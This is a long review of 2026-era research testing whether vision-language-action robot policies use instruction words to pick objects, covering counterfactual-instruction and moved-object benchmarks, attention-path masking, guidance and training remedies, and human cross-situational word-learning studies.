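In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei and colleagues changed seven aspects of LIBERO, from the camera angle to the lighting, and found that rewording the instructions lowered success less than almost any other change. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 81.5% of the time with the new wording. This doesn't show that VLAs understand paraphrases, because a robot that ignores its instructions would also cope well with new wording. When Fei and colleagues changed the goal as well, for instance from alphabet soup to a can of tomato sauce in the same scene, success fell nearly to zero, and the robots tended to carry on with the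 original task.

Zhou and colleagues kept the instruction the same but replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup. The robot picked up the soup when they asked for the dressing. They also replaced the instruction with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd", and the robot still fetched the dressing.

These two demonstrations are weaker evidence than a test that replaces the goal. When the dressing is missing or the instruction is gibberish, no action is correct, and a person might also guess that the soup was meant. But if the scene contains both the soup and the tomato sauce and the instruction names the sauce, picking up the soup is plainly wrong. *LIBERO-PRO* also includes this kind of test, with changed tasks built from familiar components, and scores for OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 nearly collapsed.

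### Newer robots

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the goal replacement with more recent policies. Two of them, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, are world action models, which also learn to predict what the camera will see next. In the simulated scenes, the newly named object was visible, within reach and of a kind that appeared in the training data, so there was no obvious reason for the robot to leave it alone.

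| Share of trials in which the robot goes for (%) | The object now named | The original object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Object | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO-Object | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| FastWAM, LIBERO-Object | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| LingBot-VA, LIBERO-Object | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2 | 94.2 |

These policies do respond to language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5 fell from 98% to 65% on LIBERO-Object and from 98% to 12% on LIBERO-Goal. But when they replaced only the nouns with random ones, it still succeeded 97% of the time on LIBERO-Object. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff, 2026) similarly found that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to changed directions such as left and right, but much less when the instruction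 named an object that wasn't there. So a drop in the score when the instruction is garbled shows that the text affects the robot, but not that the robot uses the noun to choose an object.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the object named in the instruction from the internal vectors of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. It was almost always right. They conclude that the policies encode the target but that this information doesn't control their actions. However, the probe read the vectors for the words of the instruction, which include the object's name, so its accuracy is less surprising than it sounds.

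*Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a probe on the model's representation of the image to classify whether each patch belonged to the object named in the instruction. In the world action model OpenWAM, the probe was right 51.5% of the time on average across the network, where guessing would give 50%. In a version that had learned to follow instructions better, accuracy was 77.5%. The ordinary model may well represent the word "cup", but its representation of the picture barely distinguishes the cup from other objects.

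The instruction leaves a faint mark on the vectors for the object it names. Ji and colleagues isolated this mark by comparing the vectors for the same two objects under two instructions. When they added 32 times the difference to the named object's patches, without further training, OpenWAM's success on LIBERO-CF tasks that ask for a different object rose from 3.8% to 53.0%. This helps diagnose the failure, because it shows that the rest of the network will act on the mark if it is strong enough. The method isn't a remedy in this form, because the experimenter has to know where the right object is to strengthen its patches.

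### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

*When Vision Overrides Language* proposes a remedy that leaves the VLA as it is. Counterfactual action guidance predicts the next movements twice, once with the instruction and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

a_CAG = a_uncond + ω (a_cond − a_uncond).

With ω = 1, the policy is the ordinary VLA. Suppose the drawer is at 0 cm and the stove at 40 cm, and the ordinary policy heads for 0 cm without an instruction and 24 cm when told to "put the bowl on the stove". Setting ω to 1.5, the value the researchers chose for π0.5, multiplies that 24 cm difference by 1.5, so the robot heads for 36 cm. If the instruction makes no difference to the prediction, the robot still goes to the drawer. If the ordinary prediction is already correct at 40 cm, guidance overshoots to 60 cm, although the robot can correct some of this after its next observation.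 The researchers found that too large an ω makes the movements less accurate.

The prediction without an instruction can come from the same VLA, run without the instruction, or from a separate model trained on vision alone. The separate model worked better for π0.5.

| π0.5 on LIBERO-CF (%) | Touches the named object | Completes the requested task | Completes the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
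| Guidance, same VLA | 40.5 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| Guidance, separate model | 46.3 | 21.7 | 36.2 |

Even with the separate model, the robot did the trained task more often than the requested one. Its rate on the trained task fell by 25 points, but its rate on the requested task rose by only 8.5, so in most of the trials where guidance stopped the robot from doing the trained task, it did neither task. The rate for OpenVLA-OFT, which responds least to instructions, rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%, even with an ω of 3. On real robots, guidance raised the success rate of π0.5 by an average of 17 points, but when the researchers asked for the left one of three identical cups, it still went for the middle one in seven of ten trials.

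Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, use nearly the same formula but judge it by a different standard. With it, π0 succeeds on 63% of LIBERO trials when the instruction is blank, up from 25%, and they count this as a gain in robustness. By the reasoning behind LIBERO-CF, doing the trained task without being asked is a sign that the robot is following the scene instead of the instruction. The gain is also puzzling, because with a blank instruction the formula's two predictions should be identical, so applying it should change nothing. On new combinations of familiar objects, where guidance ought to matter most, the formula didn't help on its own (48.0%, against 49.7% without it).

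### Training the policy to depend on the instruction

Lian and colleagues change the training instead. They start from Bayes' rule, which splits a policy into two factors:

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) · [ p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v) ].

The first factor, p(a | v), is what a robot would do from the scene alone. The fraction measures how much more likely the instruction becomes once someone sees the action. In the kitchen where 5% of demonstrations put the bowl on the stove, someone who sees only the room gives "put the bowl on the stove" a probability of 0.05. After watching the bowl land on the stove, they are nearly certain of that instruction, so the fraction is about 20. For the drawer, used in the other 95%, it is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If every demonstration used the drawer, the fraction would always be 1, and the policy would reduce to p(a | v).

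LangForce adds the logarithm of this fraction to what training rewards:

log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v).

Actions then score higher if they reveal something about the instruction that the scene doesn't. The average of this quantity over the training data is I(a; ℓ | v), which can't exceed H(ℓ | v), so the method is limited by how much the instructions vary for a given scene. If the data contain only one instruction for each scene, no objective can recover from them what a different instruction would have required.

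To get both factors from one network, Lian and colleagues insert 64 extra tokens into the model's input and pass only those on to the part that produces movements. Each token can use only what comes before it. Tokens placed between the image and the instruction depend on the image alone, and tokens placed after the instruction depend on both. The training loss is

L = 0.7 L_both + 0.3 L_vision − 0.1 L_ratio,

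where the first two terms measure how well each set of tokens predicts the demonstrated movements, and L_ratio stands for the log fraction. In practice, L_ratio is looser than the derivation. It uses the image-only tokens in place of the action, and since these come before the instruction, whatever they contribute to predicting it has to come from the picture.

On SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks unlike the training data, LangForce raised the success rate from 55.2% to 66.5%. Without the ratio term, which rewards informative actions, the same design reached 61.3%, so about half of the gain came from the separate vision-only path. On RoboCasa, LangForce raised the success rate from 47.8% to 52.6%. Both results are weak evidence about how the policy handles counterfactual instructions, because a policy can also improve on these benchmarks by handling objects better.

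The real-robot tests address the question more directly. Lian and colleagues trained a robot to fetch green, blue and yellow blocks from scenes with several colours, then asked for a red one. LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials and the ordinary model in 2. With four vegetables in the same scene and 100 demonstrations for each, LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the ordinary model in 71. Lian and colleagues call for data with more ambiguous scenes, which they regard as the fundamental solution.

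### Several instructions for the same scene

A small experiment in *When Vision Overrides Language* suggests how much effect such data can have. For each real scene, π0.5 received 20 demonstrations of the main task and up to two of each alternative. The researchers then tested it ten times on each of four alternative tasks. The totals below add up their results.

| Successes in 40 trials | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
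|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations of the alternatives | 3 | 8 |
| One of each | 8 | 20 |
| Two of each | 22 | 30 |

Two demonstrations of each alternative helped more than guidance alone, even though the main task still had ten times as many. There were few trials, and part of the improvement must come from learning the movements themselves, such as how to lower a cup into a basket.

Ji and colleagues produced such data on a larger scale in simulation. Their program, RoboTwin-IF, builds scenes in which a two-armed robot could do several things from the same starting position, such as pick up a red cup or a green one, and records a demonstration of each. A policy that ignores the instruction can't predict both. After training on these demonstrations, OpenWAM's success rate in new scenes of the same kind rose from 11% to 48%. *MESA* (2026), a benchmark that varies the objects and their placement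 between episodes, also makes the instruction necessary. π0.5's success rate dropped substantially when it was given a random instruction from the benchmark.

Recording new demonstrations is expensive, and often impossible for old datasets because nobody can restore the original scenes. Ji and colleagues therefore also tried a cheaper supplement, linear-decodability supervision. They pair existing images with alternative instructions and label the region of each image that the instruction refers to. The network learns to predict these regions from its internal vectors while it continues to learn its usual movements, but it never sees a demonstration of the alternative task.

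| Completes the requested task on LIBERO-CF (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| InternW0-Δ | 23.5 | 74.6 |
| OpenWAM | 5.1 | 65.1 |
| LingBot-VA | 12.3 | 29.8 |

These gains are much larger than those from guidance, but the comparison is uneven because the labels cover scenes and instructions from LIBERO-CF. In a separate run that left all labels for some scenes out of training, InternW0-Δ succeeded on 67.7% of trials in those scenes and OpenWAM on 49.6%, so most of the improvement carries over to scenes without labels. On a real robot whose demonstrations showed only a red button, all three models pressed the green or blue button on request in all ten trials, which two of them had never done before the extra training.

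The change lowered LingBot-VA's rate of valid grasps from 95% to 64% in one set of placement tasks, perhaps because the model uses some of the same parameters for pictures and movements. Long tasks also remain difficult. On the long tasks in LIBERO-CF, InternW0-Δ completed the requested task in 56% of trials and still carried out the old one in 36%.

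## Robots that reach for where an object used to be

A robot that responds to instructions may have learned only that a certain word goes with a certain movement. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduces BeTTER, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, one of which exposes such a link. The robot has to grasp either a red or a blue object, with one placed at the top and the other at the bottom. Whenever a training instruction named a colour, the red object was at the bottom, but in the test it was at the top. The test also paired instructions to take the top or bottom object with an unfamiliar layout. The robots had practised with both objects and both positions, so they already knew the movements they needed.

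| Grasps the right object (%) | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |
| π0.5 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |

A robot that ignored the colour words and always grasped something would be right half the time on average, whichever object it took. GR00T N1.6 was right only 5% of the time with either colour. To be wrong so reliably, it had to respond differently to "red" and "blue". If it took the other object whenever it failed, the colour word reveals

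1 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05 + 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.71 bits

about which object it will take, out of a possible 1 bit. The figure would be the same for a robot that was right 95% of the time. The researchers conclude that "red" triggered the downward movement that had gone with it in training.

A similar link could also produce the perfect scores on "top" and "bottom". If "top" triggers an upward movement, the robot will be right in either layout, because the word names the position. The researchers froze GR00T's vision encoder and language model while training it on these tasks, so the link from colour to movement probably formed in the parts that turn the output of those two components into actions.

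Being-H0.5 tended to take whichever object was on top. π0.5 often stalled, perhaps because the word favored the lower position and the image favored the upper one. The researchers didn't test this explanation or report the number of trials. All the percentages are multiples of five, which would fit 20 trials per instruction. If there were only 20, π0.5's scores would be hard to tell from guessing.

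### Moving the object or changing the request

An agent can also take a shortcut by linking an instruction to a remembered location. BeTTER trained π0.5 on a real robot with 100 demonstrations involving a lemon and a mangosteen. When a fruit was moved to a new position, the arm instead grasped at coordinates it had learned in training. The test doesn't show whether the arm was responding to the instruction or to the familiar scene.

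*Seeing Is Not Reaching* separates the two shortcuts by changing LIBERO-Object, in which a robot puts a named grocery item into a basket. Suppose that in the demonstrations, the soup was always at A when the instruction was to move the soup, and the juice was always at B when the instruction was to move the juice. The soup scene also contains juice, at C. If someone asks for juice in this scene, a robot with the scene shortcut goes to A, one with the instruction shortcut goes to B, and one that looks for the juice goes to C.

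Swapping the soup with another item and still asking for soup is less informative, because both shortcuts then lead the robot to A, where the soup used to be. The researchers made both changes in five tasks and recorded where each robot first closed its gripper.

| First close of the gripper (%) | Item moved: its old place | Item moved: the item itself | New request: the scene's usual target | New request: the named item's old place | New request: the named item itself |
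|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 100 | 0 | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 99.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
| π0 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 60.5 | 21 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA always followed the scene, and SmolVLA usually did. π0 and π0-FAST took the instruction shortcut, as did π0.5 in most episodes. All six robots failed almost every time after a new request, so a success rate alone would not show this difference.

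Changing the request doesn't always expose the instruction shortcut. In the ten LIBERO-Object tasks where LIBERO-PRO changes the request, π0 reached the named item in every episode of one task, which asked for soup, and in none of the other nine. Presumably the soup was still in its usual place. To detect the shortcut, an experimenter has to make sure the named object is somewhere else.

A test also has to move the object far enough. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* swapped two items, then shifted the one now in the named item's original place by 10 cm. In all nine trials, π0.5 reached for the wrong item at its shifted position. It had chosen the place from memory but still used the camera to adjust its grasp. A robot that does this can pass a test that moves the right object only slightly. When *Seeing Is Not Reaching* moved objects in LIBERO-Goal by less than 20 cm, π0-FAST reached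 them in 80% of episodes and π0 in 42.5%. Beyond 30 cm, the rates were 3% and zero.

### What the object's name attends to

π0.5 was the only one of the six that ever reached a swapped item in the five-task test. The researchers looked for the reason in the attention weights between the words of the instruction and the patches of the camera image. They started with PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which all three π models were built. When they moved a wine bottle, the attention from its name moved with it. In π0.5, the share of the name's attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. In π0 and π0-FAST, the attention didn't follow the bottle.

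Across nine moved objects, an object's own name gave it 6.4 times the average attention in π0.5, while another object's name gave it 1.3 times the average. The second figure serves as a check, because a bright bottle, for instance, might attract attention whatever the words are. In OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 1.5 and 1.4, so the name made almost no difference.

π0.5 already had this link before its training on LIBERO, whereas π0 and π0-FAST had lost it during earlier robot training. All three then learned from the same LIBERO demonstrations, so the difference can't come from those demonstrations alone.

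Attention is indirect evidence, because a network can gather information without acting on it. When the researchers asked π0.5 for a different item in an unchanged scene, attention from the item's name to the item itself was 4.5 times the average, and attention to the item standing in its old place was 2.3 times the average. Yet the arm went to the requested item in only 1% of episodes.

### Cutting one path at a time

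To find out whether the link affects the arm, the researchers blocked parts of the network's attention. Information about the instruction can take two paths to the part of π0.5 that produces movements. It can pass through the image tokens, which attend to the instruction, or the action tokens can attend to the instruction directly. Blocking either path leaves the picture, the instruction and the other path in place.

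The researchers tested two cuts to π0.5 in 200 episodes where an item had been moved. Cutting the path through the image tokens should make no difference if the model doesn't use its link between names and the picture. If the direct path pulls the arm towards the item's old place, cutting that path should help.

| π0.5, episodes out of 200 | First closes on the moved item | First closes at its old place | Completes the task |
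|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Path through the image tokens cut | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct path cut | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both paths cut | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The first column leaves out reaches in two of the five tasks, where the moved item stands in another item's usual place and the arm might end up there by habit. When those reaches are included, cutting the direct path raised the total from 43 to 104. The last column covers all five tasks.

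The two cuts have opposite effects, so the instruction steers π0.5 towards the moved item through one path and towards its old place through the other. The extra reaches disappear when both paths are cut, so they also depend on the path through the image tokens.

The researchers then gave the two paths different instructions. When the robot had to fetch orange juice, the image tokens received the correct instruction while the action tokens received one for another item. The arm went to that other item's usual place in 16 of 50 episodes. It never went there when the action tokens received the juice instruction or no instruction. The direct path can therefore carry a remembered place as well as a general tendency to return to the old one.

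When every item was in its usual place, π0.5 reached the right one in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct path cut. In a repeat of the experiment, it did so in 213 of 250 episodes with the path through the image tokens cut. Either path is usually enough, so the ordinary LIBERO test can't show which one a robot relies on. A robot that couldn't use the name to find anything in the picture might still reach the right item about 85% of the time.

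The researchers call the path through the image tokens the grounding pathway, but the name suits only π0.5. With π0's direct path cut, its arm still went to the old place in 198 of 200 episodes and never to the moved item, so the path through the image tokens evidently didn't help it find the item. Even in π0.5, the instruction doesn't fully explain why the arm went to the old place. With both paths cut, π0.5 had no information from the instruction, but its arm still went there in 86 episodes, so it must have relied on the scene.

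### Pathway-separated guidance

Cutting the direct path still left π0.5 at the old place in 61 episodes, so the researchers also tried to strengthen the other path. π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in ten steps. At each step, the network predicts a velocity v, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment. The researchers calculate it three times, once normally and once with each path cut:

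v_g = v − v(image path cut)

v_d = v − v(direct path cut)

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d.

Here v_g is the effect of the path through the image tokens, and v_d is the effect of the direct path. The robot uses ṽ in place of v for its motion and leaves the gripper command unchanged. To compute v_g, the researchers block only the main camera's access to the object names. They set a to 5 and b to 1, which removes the direct effect completely.

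To simplify, treat each prediction as the point the arm heads for. Suppose the soup has moved from 0 cm to 20 cm. The ordinary prediction is 4 cm. It is 2 cm with the image path cut and 10 cm with the direct path cut, so v_g is 2 and v_d is −6. The formula gives 4 + 5·2 + 6 = 20 cm, which is where the soup is. Counterfactual action guidance, which amplifies the effect of the instruction as a whole, can send the arm further from the soup. If the prediction without any instruction is 8 cm, the instruction moves the arm 4 cm closer to the old place. Amplifying this shift by 1.5 sends the arm to 2 cm.

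| Share of episodes (%) | Reaches the moved item, LIBERO-Object | Completes the task, LIBERO-Object | Ordinary LIBERO success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 22.0 | 16.6 | 96.7 |
| With counterfactual action guidance | 26.6 | 16.4 | 87.7 |
| With pathway-separated guidance | 52.6 | 40.8 | 95.2 |

With counterfactual action guidance, the robot reached for the moved soup 5 times out of 50, down from 21. Most of the time it reached for the butter, which was now where the soup had been.

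The gain from pathway-separated guidance is smaller when parts of the test are excluded. Without the five tasks in which the moved item stands in another item's usual place, success rose from 8.8% to 25.2%. The researchers had chosen a and b on 11 tasks whose starting positions partly overlap with those in the test. On episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting position with those 11 tasks, success rose from 13.9% to 28.2%.

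π0.5 reached neither the moved milk nor the moved BBQ sauce in any of 50 episodes each. With guidance, it reached the milk in 46 and the BBQ sauce in none. The two zeros in the behavioural test had different causes. π0.5 had a working link between the word "milk" and the carton, but something else controlled the arm. For the BBQ sauce, it seems to have had little to amplify, since the name drew no more attention to the sauce than the names of other items did. When the researchers applied the same method to π0, it reached the moved item in only 6 of 500 episodes.

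A robot that goes to the old place every time may therefore still be able to find the object by name. This is stronger evidence than recovering the object's name from the network's internal vectors with a classifier, because guidance changes where the arm goes. The experimenters also don't have to supply the object's location, as Ji and colleagues did when they strengthened the right patches of the image. When the researchers replaced v_g with a push towards the object's true position, reaches for LIBERO-Goal objects that had been moved more than 30 cm rose from 50% to 81%, so the robot's own signal was much weaker than it could have been.

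The masking results come from five simulated tasks and two related models. The two paths also aren't fully separate, because the instruction tokens in π0.5 can attend to the image before the action tokens attend to them, so the direct path carries some visual information too. The scene may also steer the arm to a familiar place through the image tokens.

### Evidence from other experiments

Other groups' results support parts of this account. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* cites Shi and colleagues (2026), who also found that blocking the direct path has little effect on the original LIBERO tasks. It also cites Swann and colleagues (2026), who could redirect π0.5's arm to the other target by transplanting image tokens from a run with a different instruction. They found location information in later text tokens as well, so that information isn't confined to the image path.

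In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, the researchers describe an idealised form of the instruction shortcut as a lookup,

k(ℓ) = argmin_j d( f(ℓ), f(ℓ_j) ),

where f turns an instruction into an internal representation and d measures the distance between two representations. A new instruction ℓ then triggers the behaviour that went with the nearest training instruction ℓ_j. They tested this on 45 LIBERO-Goal runs in which π0.5 had responded to a changed instruction by carrying out a different familiar task. In 34 of them, that task's instruction was the nearest of the ten in the model's internal representation. A comparison based only on the words picked the right task in 22.

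They also replaced this internal representation with one from another task throughout each run. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. The replacement included the other task's opening image, so the instruction may not account for the whole effect. None of the runs completed the other task.

Jiang and colleagues report results that seem to conflict with those of *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. After a new request in LIBERO-Object, their π0.5 went for the original target in 86.5% of trials, compared with 18% in the table above. The choice of scenes probably explains part of the difference. Judging by the distances in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, the suite's ten items share two usual places, five items to each. If the new item and the original one share a usual place, both shortcuts lead to the original item. *Seeing Is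 Not Reaching* left out such pairs. If replacements were chosen at random, four in nine would be of this kind, and a robot that behaved as in the table would go for the original target a little over half the time. The rest of the gap may come from differences in how the two groups trained or instructed the model.

Jiang and colleagues also show an example in which π0.5's attention stays on the tomato sauce after the instruction changes to BBQ sauce. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because BBQ sauce was the only one of five items in a similar test in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* whose name failed to single it out. Jiang and colleagues also caution that their attention results don't establish a cause.

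Some earlier behavioural scores also need correcting. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* describes a fault in LIBERO-PRO's published evaluation code, which the benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged. When the benchmark changed the task, the code gave the robot the old instruction but scored it on the new task. Part of the near-collapse that Zhou and colleagues reported may therefore come from robots following the old instruction. With the fault corrected, π0.5 succeeded on 53% of the changed LIBERO-Spatial tasks and on 11% to 21% in the other three suites. The fault doesn't affect tests that move an object and keep the instruction.

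### Several scenes for the same instruction

Showing a robot several instructions in the same scene makes the scene shortcut less useful. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* does the same for the instruction shortcut by showing the robot one instruction in several scenes that require different movements. The paper tests this on a real robot arm, with 400 demonstrations per model. At unfamiliar positions, a model trained on one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials. A model trained on four layouts succeeded in 30, or in 35 when each training update included matching demonstrations from two layouts. At familiar positions, all three models succeeded in at least 37 of 40 trials.

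The scenes have to look different as well. In a simulated version, mirroring LIBERO-Object scenes from front to back changed the required movement but left the most prominent objects in similar parts of the image. After training on these scenes, π0.5's success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. It could no longer rely on the instruction alone, but the image didn't clearly show which movement was right. Mirroring from left to right avoided this problem.

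Even with suitable scenes, π0.5 improved mainly on the distinctions that the training data required. In one set of tests based on LIBERO-Spatial, the researchers asked it to put a bowl somewhere new. Before the extra training, it put the bowl in the original place in 29 of 30 trials, and afterwards in 3. But every LIBERO-Spatial instruction in the training data asked for the same black bowl, and when the researchers named a different object, the robot still usually picked up the bowl.

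## What these tests can show about understanding

An agent's success on one of these tests is weak evidence of how it will do on another, because each design exposes a different shortcut.

The table compares the designs described so far, assuming the agent passes each test. With removed inputs, the agent passes if it clearly beats models that get only one kind of input. With masked pathways, it passes if it still finds a moved object after researchers cut the direct path from the instruction to the movements.

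| Design | Example | Shortcut that a pass rules out | Shortcut that it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised counts | Messenger games in which the same three entities always appear together | Learning names by counting which words and entities appear together | Recognising a game and remembering its roles; matching sentences to entities by how they move |
| Held-out roles | Messenger's test games | Acting on the role an entity had in training | Learning names by counting; matching by movement |
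| Coded words | Text adventures and puzzles with random strings for names | Relying on what the words usually suggest | Memorising a game that never changes; recognising a familiar puzzle by its rules |
| Removed inputs | Questions about a picture, asked without the picture | Any one-input rule that the baselines were able to learn | One-input rules that the baselines missed; combining text and picture without finding what the text describes |
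| Reordered words | Two phrases with the same words and different targets | Treating the text as a bag of words | Taking the first noun as the target, whatever the relation between the nouns |
| Counterfactual instructions | A request for juice where the robot learned to fetch soup | Doing the scene's usual task | Going to the place where the juice usually stands |
| Moved objects | A request for soup after someone has moved it | Going to a remembered place | Fetching the scene's usual object by sight, whatever the instruction |
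| Masked pathways | π0.5 with the direct path cut | Explaining the reach by the direct path alone | Habits that run through the remaining path |

An agent can also pass two of these tests separately and fail them in combination. Suppose the usual instruction in a scene is to fetch the soup. A robot looks for the soup when it gets that instruction, but when asked for anything else, it goes to where it remembers that object being. It finds the soup after someone moves it, and it fetches the juice if the juice is in its usual place. It fails only when asked for juice that has moved, so an experimenter has to change the instruction and move the requested object in the same trial to expose the failure.

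### What follows from a pass

The sceptical argument behind these experiments has three steps:

1. A rule that doesn't connect the words to what they describe would pass the test.
2. A pass therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that follows the rule from one that understands the words.
3. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the agent understands them.

Bayes' rule shows how weak. Write U for "the agent understands the words" and N for "it doesn't". Then

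P(U | pass) / P(N | pass) = [P(pass | U) / P(pass | N)] · [P(U) / P(N)].

Suppose a test is passed by 95% of agents that understand the words and 90% of agents that don't understand them. Someone who initially thought an agent was equally likely to understand or not should be 51% confident that it understands after it passes. If the experimenter prevents agents from using word–object statistics to pass, so that only 5% of those without understanding succeed, the same person should be 95% confident after a pass.

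The first step depends on how likely training is to produce a rule of this kind, not just on whether such a rule exists. A table listing the right action for every situation would pass any finite test, so if the mere possibility of such a table counted, no test could provide evidence of anything. Baselines are useful because they show that training does produce such rules. In Embodied Question Answering, a model given only the question answered nearly half of the questions correctly, so models evidently learn the regularity linking questions to answers from ordinary training. Training on Messenger's 44 games, however, is very unlikely to produce a table of right moves for 32 games with new roles, so the possibility of one hardly weakens the evidence from EMMA's 85% score.

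The argument also doesn't show that the agent lacks understanding. EMMA could have won Messenger's single-combination training games by remembering the roles, but its attention weights show that it learned the names anyway. People can take shortcuts too. Crowdworkers found the right object for most of the scrambled phrases, but that doesn't suggest they couldn't use word order.

A test gives evidence against understanding only if the shortcut fails it and an agent with understanding would probably pass it. Messenger's test games may not meet the second condition, since G-ID lost most of them although it had no names to learn. An agent can also fail because it doesn't use an ability it has, as π0.5 did when it failed to reach the moved milk.

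### Words that people learn from co-occurrence

There is good psychological evidence that people also learn words from what appears together, so an objector may ask why counting should be evidence that an agent lacks understanding. In *Rapid Word Learning Under Uncertainty via Cross-Situational Statistics*, Yu and Smith (2007) gave 38 students a task much like Messenger without the game. On each trial, the students saw two, three or four pictures of uncommon objects, such as a rasp or a facial sauna, and heard the same number of invented words. The order of the words was unrelated to the positions of the pictures. Each condition had 18 word–picture pairs, each of which occurred six times in a session of under six minutes.

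The students then heard one word at a time and chose among four pictures, so guessing would have given them 4.5 of the 18 on average. They got more than 16 right when the earlier trials had shown two pictures, more than 13 with three and almost 10 with four. Before the test, many had said they were sure they knew none of the pairs.

In a second experiment, 28 other students always saw four pictures at a time. They learned 5.1 of nine pairs after eight repetitions and 5.5 after twelve, but 9.5 of 18 pairs after only six. As a share of the list, these results are about the same. Yu and Smith attribute the larger number of pairs learned from the longer list to its having fewer accidental pairings. With N pairs in all and C on each trial, a given wrong picture accompanies a word on an average share of

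(C − 1) / (N − 1)

of that word's trials. This is 3/8 for nine pairs and 3/17 for 18. In Messenger's single-combination games, C and N are both 3, so the share is 1, and a student who only watched which names and symbols were present would be as stuck as BAM.

Infants manage a simpler version. Smith and Yu (2008), in *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, tested 28 infants aged about 12 months and 27 aged about 14 months. Each saw 30 slides showing two of six coloured shapes while a loudspeaker played their two names. Each shape appeared with its name ten times, and training took less than four minutes. The infants then saw two shapes for eight seconds while one name was repeated, and 46 of the 55 looked longer, on average, at the matching shape. At each age, the preference was reliable for four of the six words.

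These results don't show that people keep a full tally. In *Propose but verify*, Trueswell, Medina and colleagues (2013) defend a rival account in which a learner remembers only a single guess about a word's meaning. If the guessed object is there the next time the word occurs, the learner keeps the guess, and otherwise makes a new one. After a wrong guess, a learner with a tally still remembers the other objects that were present, so it should do better than chance on the next trial, whereas a learner with one guess has to start again. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2022), Trueswell and colleagues found that success on a trial depended on success on the trial just before it, but not on the trial before that. Eye movements followed the same pattern.

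A single guess is enough to explain scores like those of the students. A learner with perfect memory for its current guess would, after six occurrences of a word in the first experiment, hold the right one with a probability of roughly

1 − (1 − 1/C) · [1 − (18 − C)/(17C)]⁵.

The term (18 − C)/17 is the chance that a wrongly guessed picture is absent the next time, and 1/C is the chance that a new guess is right. The formula gives 17.6 of the 18 pairs with two pictures on each trial, 15.9 with three and 13.7 with four. The students scored somewhat below all three figures, as people who sometimes forget their guesses would. Their final scores therefore can't distinguish between the two accounts, just as a grounding test can't distinguish between two agents whose methods would both pass. *An Integrative Account of Constraints on Cross-Situational Learning* (Yurovsky and Frank, 2014) tries to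 combine the two views, and notes that human statistical learning may be much more limited than researchers had believed.

Both kinds of learner still rely on words and objects occurring together, so the objection doesn't depend on the tally. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives it further support. The study trained a fairly generic neural network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore at various times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. That is about a fortieth of the footage in the later study of 48 children described above. The network learned many of the links between words and objects in the child's daily life and could apply some of them to new examples. Mao, in a summary for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, adds that the network struggled to name objects in unfamiliar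 scenes. The experiment shows that one child's recordings contain enough information to learn these links by association, but not that the child learned them that way.

### What the word is tied to

The objection is right that learning by co-occurrence doesn't disqualify a link between a word and a thing. BAM learned its names by counting, and they still worked in games it had never played. It tied "plane" to the plane's symbol, which it could find anywhere on the grid. The robot policy GR00T N1.6 also learned from co-occurrence, but it apparently tied "red" to a downward movement.

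How an agent learned a link between a word and an object is a separate question from what it can do with that link. Messenger's single-combination games test how the agent learned it. Hanjie and colleagues argue that this matters in practice because some things in the world may only ever appear together, and an agent can't learn which word refers to which of them by counting. Tests with moved objects and new requests show what the agent can do with a link, whether it came from counts, rewards or a teacher.

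By this standard, the experiments with people are also fairly weak tests of understanding. The students chose among the same pictures they had seen in training. Each of the six shapes shown to the infants had its own bright colour, so an infant who took "bosa" to mean the colour would have looked at the right shape every time.

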